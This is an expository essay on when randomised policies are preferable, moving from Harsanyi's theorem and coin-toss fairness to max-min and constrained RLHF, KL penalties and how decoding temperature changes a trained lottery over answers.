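Suppose an agent gives out two units, one after the other, to claimants X and Y, and f is the minimum of their returns. Giving the first unit to X and the second to Y always ends at (1, 1), so E[f(G)] is 1. Tossing a fair coin independently for each unit ends at (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1), with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so E[f(G)] is 1/2. Both policies have expected returns of (1, 1), so f(E[G]) is 1 for both.

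As in the earlier example with two rooms, the agent can follow "first X, then Y" with only a clock, but it needs memory if chance decides who gets the first unit. So Skalse and Abate's claim that a max-min agent may need to track past rewards is right only if the objective is the expected minimum.

Randomness can become necessary again when two expected scores matter at once. Main and Randour describe a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for a train that is often delayed by a strike. The commuter wants a probability above 90% of arriving within 40 minutes and an average journey under 27 minutes. No deterministic plan meets both requirements, but a random mixture of "always try the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. Each requirement alone limits the average of a score given to each run, which for punctuality is 1 if the commuter arrives within 40 minutes and 0 otherwise.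 Together they form a constrained problem like the one with a left and a right state.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, had already given an argument that rules out any preference for the toss. Society chooses among lotteries over a finite set of social states, each of which describes everyone's situation. The theorem has three assumptions:

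1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is called Pareto indifference.

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, note that all the weights can be positive under the stronger condition that society prefers a lottery whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

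The theorem has a short proof. Let U(p) be the list of everyone's expected utilities under lottery p, and let W(p) be society's. By Pareto indifference, W depends only on this list, so W(p) = F(U(p)) for some function F. Now mix two lotteries p and q with weights α and 1 − α. Expected utilities are linear in probabilities, so

F(αU(p) + (1 − α)U(q)) = αF(U(p)) + (1 − α)F(U(q)).

This equation means F has no curvature anywhere on the set of possible utility lists, so F must be a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

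If the weights for X and Y are equal, the toss is worth as much as giving the kidney to X. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting an assumption. If each person's utility is their own return, only a weighted sum satisfies both assumptions. With a nonlinear f, f(E[G]) satisfies Pareto indifference but breaks the second assumption, and E[f(G)] does the reverse. The expected minimum breaks Pareto indifference in the table, where it is 0 for one coin toss and 5 for the other, although both recipients are indifferent between the tosses.

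### When one reward function can replace several

Skalse and Abate prove a version of this theorem for MDPs. They ask when a single reward function, with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor, can replace several rewards and an objective that combines them. The new reward must rank all policies in the same order as the objective. They argue that matching only the best policy is not enough, because learning algorithms rarely find it in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the policies they do find. Their theorem is that if a reward function reproduces this order, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

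The proof of Harsanyi's theorem carries over, with occupancy measures in place of lotteries, because every return is linear in them. If policies with equal expected-return vectors tie under the objective, the new return is a function of J, and the same equation shows that this function is a weighted sum plus a constant. (Skalse and Abate's definition of an objective doesn't require such ties, but their proof uses them. It also relies on a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open. The set includes its boundary, so this is false, but the proof works if it starts from an interior point.)

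Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can therefore reproduce the order given by max-min welfare or by a constraint. This is the precise sense in which Sutton's reward hypothesis fails for such problems. (The list of degenerate cases for max-min is incomplete. If the second reward is always twice the first and returns can have either sign, the smaller return rises whenever the first does, so the first reward alone gives the right order.)

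An objective can fail this test and still never require a randomised policy. A lexicographic objective, for example, maximises the first return and uses the second only to break ties. Except in degenerate cases, no single reward reproduces its whole order. In a finite MDP, however, its best point is a vertex, and that vertex also maximises a weighted sum with a large enough weight on the first return. The kidney case fails even the weaker test of whether a single reward can have the same best policy as the objective, because no reward makes the coin toss the only optimum.

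Skalse and Abate also show that a score given to each run separately usually can't be expressed as a single Markov reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every conceivable run in the same order, then each return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no reward function has a return equal to the logarithm of another's, for example, unless that other return never varies.

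They leave open whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, but it can't be dropped entirely. With a discount factor of 0.2 and possible rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 at every step, the first step at which two runs differ determines which has the higher return, because all later steps together can shift the difference by at most a quarter of that step's weight. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 leaves the order of all runs unchanged, but the new returns are not a rescaled version of the old ones.

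Maximising E[f(G)] becomes an ordinary MDP problem if the state includes the step number and the rewards collected so far, and the agent receives f(G) as its reward when the process ends. No such extension works in general for f(E[G]) when f is nonlinear, because the expected value of any reward assigned to histories is linear in their probabilities, and f(E[G]) is not.

### The case for tossing the coin

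Diamond argues that the toss gives both patients a "fair shake". Each has a half chance of getting the kidney, whereas giving it directly to X leaves Y with no chance, even though Y's claim is just as strong. On this view, how good or bad a decision is depends partly on how it is made.

Epstein and Segal cite a court case that followed a shipwreck in 1841. A seaman named Holmes had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because a lottery treats people with equal rights equally and guards against partiality. The second reason is much less controversial. Even a planner who maximises a weighted sum can accept it, because the toss ties with the fixed choices when corruption is ignored, and the risk of corruption breaks the tie in favour of the toss.

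To capture the first reason, Epstein and Segal replace society's independence axiom, a part of expected utility theory, with two other conditions. Independence requires that if p is better than q, then a lottery between p and some r is better than the same lottery with q in place of p. Their conditions apply to lotteries p and q that society considers equally good:

- **Mixture symmetry:** a lottery that gives p with probability 1/3 and q with probability 2/3 is as good as one with these probabilities swapped, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities.
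- **Randomisation preference:** if one person prefers p and another prefers q, an even lottery between them is strictly better than either.

Together with continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, these hold exactly when society maximises a quadratic function of the expected utilities that increases in each of them and is strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means here that the average of two equally good utility lists is better than either. For two people, an example is

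λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with λ at least 0 and below 1.

At λ = 0 this is twice the product, so it gives the same ranking as Nash welfare. As λ approaches 1, it approaches the square of the total. Tossing a coin for the kidney scores (1 + λ)/2 and a fixed choice scores λ, so the toss is better for every λ below 1, but its advantage shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1.

Mixture symmetry is more restrictive than it looks. With three recipients, (1, 2, 4) and (4, 1, 2) have the same Nash product, 8. Mixing them with weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives a product of about 10.7, while swapping the weights gives about 10.2. Anyone who accepts Nash welfare for three people must therefore reject mixture symmetry. The argument for the toss needs only the second condition.

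### The case against

The strongest argument for independence is that tossing a coin cannot lead to a better outcome than giving the kidney directly to X. If the coin lands heads, X gets the kidney, as X would have without the toss. If it lands tails, Y gets it, which is equally good. It is therefore hard to see how the toss could be better beforehand. This argument relies on a principle Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out.

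Rejecting the principle can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose that organising the toss delays the operation and reduces the kidney's value to 0.9. The toss still gives both patients an expected return of 0.45, so it beats giving an intact kidney to X under both the minimum and the product of expected returns. But however the coin lands, the result is worse than a transplant without the delay.

Combining chances also differs from combining goods. Epstein and Segal discuss someone who is indifferent between a bottle of wine and a steak. That person might well prefer some of each, because the two go together at dinner. A coin toss between them never produces both, so the two cannot complement each other. The same is true of a coin toss between "X gets the kidney" and "Y gets the kidney". Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, argues that the postulates of expected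 utility theory are inescapable standards of rationality for policy decisions.

A defender of the toss can reply that the outcomes, fully described, are not equally good. "X gets the kidney after a fair toss" is better than "X gets the kidney because the hospital picked X". The philosopher John Broome has developed this reply, which keeps State Dominance and makes fairness part of the value of the outcomes. In an MDP, this would mean adding a "toss" action with its own successor states and a bonus for fairness. A policy that always chooses "toss" is deterministic, since the chance is now in the transition. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but point out that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them or whether one can do so without contradiction.

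They also consider justifying the toss by supposing that the patients value chances differently from expected utility theory. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss has a total value of 1.2, and even a planner who only adds up values prefers it. But the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory usually don't support this. In one common form, a risk-averse person multiplies the benefit by the square of its probability, so a half chance is worth 0.25 and the toss has a total value of only 0.5. Bradley and Stefánsson favour a theory in which people and planners can value chances as goods in themselves. This justifies the toss more robustly, but it requires rejecting Harsanyi's view that chances have no value in themselves.

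### Should the loser get another toss?

If tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to X, it seems that tossing again should still be better after X has won. The hospital would then keep tossing, and nobody would ever get the kidney. Critics conclude from this that Diamond's position is inconsistent over time.

The economist Mark Machina answered this kind of charge in his 1989 paper *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*. A mother has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Her son loses the toss, reminds her of this preference and asks for another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance. In Machina's view, her preferences are consistent because they were always about the whole procedure, and a risk already borne still matters after it is over.

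Epstein and Segal turn this into a rule that, at a later stage, the planner should rank the remaining options by their effect on the whole original lottery, including the branch that didn't happen. If X has won the first toss, giving X the kidney completes a plan that gave each patient a chance of 1/2. Tossing again after this result would leave X with an overall chance of 1/4 and Y with 3/4, reducing the minimum of the expected returns from 1/2 to 1/4.

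The rule matters even when nobody asks for another toss. In an example from Epstein and Segal, a planner has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then expects 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

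Suppose X wins the health, and the planner applies the product again to what is left. Keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to Y gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the planner would abandon the plan. But if the planner did this whoever won, each person's expected utility would be only 6.5, and the product would be 42.25. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, the branch in which Y would have won still counts. Keeping to the plan then gives 49 and changing it after X's win gives 45, so the planner keeps to it.

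In an MDP, the problem arises only if the planner recomputes the policy along the way instead of computing it once and following it. Under E[f(G)], recomputing is safe as long as the planner remembers what each person has received, but under f(E[G]) the planner must also account for what each person could have received.

The reply shows that a preference for fair chances can be consistent, but it leaves open when the chances begin. Epstein and Segal report Harsanyi's 1975 objection that the accidents of birth and life are already a great lottery, so an official one is superfluous. Few people think redistributing genes at random would be an improvement, for instance. Epstein and Segal answer that genes have already been assigned by chance, and by their rule a second lottery need not help and may do harm. But their theory doesn't specify the starting date or people's weights at that point.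 If the kidney patients' illnesses count as part of an earlier lottery, the theory doesn't determine whether X and Y still have equal claims when they reach the hospital.

### People who choose to randomise

Experiments suggest that people randomise on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked subjects to choose between the same lotteries several times. Some repetitions were far apart. Others were consecutive, and subjects knew in advance that the question would repeat. In both settings, a large majority gave different answers to the same question. Forgetfulness or a change of taste might explain this for distant repetitions, but hardly for consecutive ones. Some subjects also paid a small fee to choose by coin flip.

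Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two options can't be better than both of them. Someone who follows the axiom might toss a coin when indifferent, but would never pay to do so. The results therefore count against Harsanyi's first assumption, expected utility, as a description of how individuals choose. They are weaker evidence about the kidney case, because the subjects were choosing for themselves and had no competing claims to balance. They can't show that the axiom is wrong as a standard of rationality.

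*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of this behaviour in which a person has preferences over lotteries and picks the best of all the mixtures of the available options. A more common explanation is that tastes fluctuate at random. The two theories predict different effects from adding an option.

The three earlier options show the difference. If only A = (10, 0) and C = (4, 4) are available, a planner who maximises the minimum of the expected returns always chooses C. Adding B = (0, 10) makes an even lottery between A and B the best choice, so the probability of choosing A rises from 0 to 1/2 because A is useful only in combination with B. Fluctuating tastes could not produce this pattern, because a planner who never ranks A above C has no reason to start choosing A when B is added.

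## A language model for groups that disagree

We can treat a language model as a policy that draws an answer to each prompt. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) defines the policy as a map from prompts to probability distributions over answers. A model builds its answer from tokens (words or parts of words), but for now we treat each whole answer as one action.

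Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. Group 1 gives a reward of 1 to A and 0 to B, and group 2 does the reverse, so A earns (1, 0) and B earns (0, 1). If the model answers A with probability x, the expected rewards are (x, 1 − x), as in the earlier lottery between two recipients. Max-min welfare is highest at x = 1/2, while a weighted sum is highest when the model always gives the answer preferred by the group with more weight, or is the same for every x if the weights are equal.

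The difference comes from the way developers train language models, which usually adds a term that isn't a reward at all.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, which gives the reference model. People then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

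E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when π and π_ref give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The penalty preserves useful behaviour that the reward model doesn't measure, and β sets its strength.

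*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this objective is strictly concave in the answer probabilities and that its only maximiser is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer that the reference model might give keeps a positive probability, so the optimal policy randomises even for a single reward function.

However, that probability may be tiny. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers a population in which 80% prefer one answer and 20% the other. The reward model turns these shares into a reward difference of log 4. If the reference model is neutral and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the majority's answer become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β, and smaller values make the odds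 even more extreme.

### A weighted sum with one fair optimum

Now let the reference model answer A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and let β = 0.5. The max-min objective is

min(x, 1 − x) − 0.5 KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At x = 1/2, the penalty pulls towards the reference model and raises the objective at a rate of 0.5 log 4 = 0.693 as x increases. Below 1/2 the minimum also rises with x, at a rate of 1. Above 1/2 the minimum falls at a rate of 1, which outweighs the pull. The optimum is therefore still an even lottery. (With β above 0.72 the pull would win. At β = 1, for example, the optimum gives A with probability 0.60.)

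If we replace the minimum with a weighted sum of the two groups' rewards and keep the penalty, each choice of weights has exactly one best policy.

| Weight on group 1 | Best probability of A | Smaller expected reward | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.412 |
| 0.153 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.388 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.905 |

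With weights of 0.153 and 0.847, the even lottery is the unique optimum. We can check this with the formula for the maximiser, because 0.8 exp(0.153/0.5) and 0.2 exp(0.847/0.5) are both about 1.087.

Such weights exist for any finite number of groups and answers. The smallest of several rewards equals their lowest weighted average, so max-min is a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent then chooses the weights. *MPO* (2025) uses the same link between the two objectives. The penalised score is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. The minimax theorem then guarantees a pair (π*, w*) in which each is a best reply to the other. So π* is the max-min policy, and it also maximises the weighted sum at w*. Strict concavity makes it the only maximiser. In the table, the opponent's choice is 0.153, the weight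 that makes the best penalised score lowest.

Without the penalty, the first part of the argument still holds but the last step fails. The correct weights are then equal and every policy ties, as with the Lagrange multiplier in the two-state problem.

A single reward function can therefore produce the fair lottery, but only because the penalty is nonlinear in the policy. The earlier result that a weighted sum always has a deterministic optimum still applies to the reward term. Subtracting the strictly convex penalty from that term can make a mixture of the two answers optimal.

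The weights also have no meaning apart from the penalty. Group 2 gets a weight of 0.847 because the reference model makes A more likely than B. If it made B more likely by the same amount, the weights would swap. When the penalty is small, the weights must be very accurate. If the weight on group 1 is too high by 0.01, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.51 at β = 0.5, to 0.55 at β = 0.1 and to 0.88 at β = 0.01. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how the policy concentrates on the best answer for the developer's chosen weights as the penalty approaches zero.

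### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the max-min objective with a KL penalty to RLHF. The method first sorts users into groups by fitting several reward models and repeatedly assigning each user to the model that best predicts their choices. It then trains the language model in small steps. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty.

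In the example with A and B, this procedure would hover around x = 1/2. A step for group 1 raises x at a rate of 1.693 and a step for group 2 lowers it at a rate of 0.307, so the two balance when about 15.3% of the steps are for group 1. That share is the correct weight, so nobody has to compute it.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but long, while the max-min version made them positive and short.

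The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Each of the three datasets had two groups of users with opposite preferences: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, brief or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Each pair of figures lists the two groups in the order given above.

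| Training | School / PhD | Brief / thorough | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for the smaller group's gains, because the max-min model seems to have had data from equal numbers of users in each group. The gains over that row are between 1 and 8 percentage points, and they look larger against the last row. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when one group supplies much less data. Its own method, which learns features that the groups' rewards share, did better in almost all of its experiments.

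None of these results shows that the model learned a lottery. A short, positive review pleases both groups, like the compromise C = (6, 6) in the earlier choice among three options. It's harder to write an answer that is both friendly and unfriendly, but Chakraborty and colleagues report only average scores, not how often the model gave each kind of answer, so their results can't distinguish a lottery from a middling compromise.

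They also prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It measures how far the policy falls short of each group's ideal policy when the reward is learned from everyone's pooled comparisons. It doesn't rule out a better single reward. By the minimax argument, the right weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives exactly their max-min policy, though finding the weights requires knowing each group's reward.

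### A limit on harmful answers

Developers can also train a language model under a constraint. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the language model to maximise expected helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, using a Lagrange multiplier that they adjusted during training.

They began with Alpaca-7B and trained it in three rounds, adding prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, human raters marked 53.08% of answers as harmful before this training and 2.45% after it. Helpfulness also rose, by 364 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise comparisons) according to human judges and by 245 according to GPT-4.

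Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight should do equally well once training ends, because the KL penalty makes the best policy for each multiplier unique. Seven trials can easily miss that weight, and an adjustable multiplier may also help by changing the course of training.

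Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep every answer below the harm limit, but this was hard to train, so they limited average harm instead. This change can let dangerous answers through. Suppose a model can either comply with a dangerous request, for a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 1, or refuse, for a helpfulness of 0 and a harm of −1. If average harm must be at most 0 and there is no KL penalty, the best policy complies half the time. A user who asks repeatedly will soon get the dangerous answer, so randomising is a poor safeguard, even though it may be a fair way to divide a benefit.

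Dai and colleagues tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, which leaves less room for such offsetting. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two later methods that change the form of the constraint. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* keeps the limit on the average cost and addresses the oscillation seen in the two-state problem. It aims to make the final policy converge, not only the average over all rounds.

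### Average scores and answer frequencies

Recent work on several groups still mostly reports scores. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write travel plans for groups, using 6,000 requests and four ways of computing the reward. All four raised the average benefit to the group, but three lowered the fairness score from its initial 48.11. The fourth, DecompR, raised fairness to 49.82 and group utility from 6.17 to 7.07. The travellers share one plan, so the gain comes from a better compromise rather than from choosing between plans at random.

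*APPA* (2026) compares three ways of combining group rewards: taking the average, taking the minimum, and giving more weight to groups that have done badly so far. The third method reached a fairness index of at least 0.999 on one task, where 1 means all groups receive equal rewards, even if those rewards are low. The index doesn't measure how often the model gives each answer. According to the paper, training on the minimum alone can stall because each step ignores every group but one.

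Slocum and colleagues work on the frequencies themselves, splitting the KL penalty into an entropy bonus of strength α and a term of strength β that favours answers the reference model finds likely. In ordinary RLHF the two strengths are equal. If α = 1 and the reference model is neutral, the model gives the majority answer 80% of the time and the minority answer 20% of the time. If the reference model instead favours the majority answer 80 to 20, keeping α = 1 and setting β = 0.1 raises the majority answer's share to 82%.

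Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. The second account is more accurate, because without the penalty the majority's answer would have probability 1. But Slocum and colleagues are right that a single coefficient can't control diversity and closeness to the reference model separately.

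Proportional sampling differs from the max-min policy, which here is an even lottery, and both satisfy fewer users on average than always giving the majority's answer. If a random user from the 80/20 population asks the question, the majority's answer satisfies that user with probability 80%, compared with 68% for proportional sampling and 50% for the even lottery. Some disagreement is also noise. Slocum and colleagues, who used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, suggest that favouring the majority can filter out errors. In practice they found that a setting between ordinary RLHF and full proportionality worked best.

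*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes proportionality an axiom, meaning that answer probabilities should reflect each group's share of the population. *Sample What You Say* (2026) is about training models to sample from the distributions they state. It also describes GAPO, a 2025 method that rewards an answer more when it is rare among the model's recent samples. If seven of ten samples are A and the target is an even split between A and B, A gets a reward of 1 − (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.8 and B gets 1.2. As in the exploration problems, the reward changes with the policy's behaviour, so it can lead to a randomised policy that no fixed reward would make uniquely optimal.

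| Work | What it evaluates or targets |
|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Average rewards and win rates for each group |
| Dai and colleagues | Reward, harm, Elo scores and the share of harmful answers |
| *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* | Average utility and fairness scores |
| *APPA* | Equality of rewards between groups |
| Slocum and colleagues | Variety across repeated samples, and answer probabilities |
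| *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* | Answer probabilities compared with group sizes |
| *Sample What You Say* | Sampled distribution compared with a stated one |

Cyclic preferences are a separate reason to randomise. They occur when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes training models to follow a randomised voting rule that can handle them.

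### Decoding can undo the lottery

Training produces a distribution over answers, but a user sees only what the decoding method selects. Sampling at temperature 1 follows the trained probabilities. Sampling at any other temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low temperature favours likely answers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the limit at T = 0 is greedy decoding, which is deterministic because it always takes the most likely next token.

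Temperature does not affect the even lottery between A and B until it reaches zero. Greedy decoding then has to break a tie, and in a real model, if one option has a probability of 50.1%, the group that prefers it wins every time. Changing the temperature alters most other lotteries. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that such a change preserves a distribution only if it is uniform or deterministic.

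Suppose B is worth 2 to group 2 instead of 1. With the same reference model and penalty, the max-min policy answers A with probability 2/3.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Expected rewards | Smaller reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | (0.59, 0.83) | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | (0.97, 0.06) | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The table assumes that each answer is a single token. For longer answers, greedy decoding may miss the likeliest one. If "Yes" has probability 0.4 and two longer answers that begin with "No" have 0.3 each, greedy decoding picks "No" as the first token, because its total probability is 0.6, and ends up with an answer whose probability is only 0.3. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably restore variety in long answers. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a temperature of 1.4 produced more varied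 stories but also many strings that weren't words. Doubling the strength of their entropy bonus relative to β increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage.

Evaluations can therefore test a different policy from the one that was trained. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, but used greedy decoding for their plots of reward against harm. A policy can meet a limit on average harm when its answers are sampled and still exceed that limit under greedy decoding.

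Greedy decoding still keeps any variety that comes from the prompts. In tests of travel recommendations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that entropy rose with temperature in all six settings. But when the traveller's persona varied, greedy decoding produced almost as many destinations on average (17.6) as a temperature of 0.2 did (17.8).

A deterministic model can satisfy max-min if the objective averages over many prompts, as Chakraborty and colleagues' objective does. The model could give group 1's preferred answer to half of the prompts and group 2's to the rest, so that variation across prompts replaces randomisation in the model. Greedy decoding won't produce this balance by itself. If the trained model slightly favours group 1's answer on every prompt, greedy decoding will give that answer every time.

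Developers can also avoid choosing between A and B. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to present several defensible views in one answer. If such an answer is worth 0.6 to each group, both groups get more than the even lottery's expected reward, and they get it in every conversation. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies models that offer several answers and let the user pick. If the model offers both A and B, each group gets its full reward of 1.
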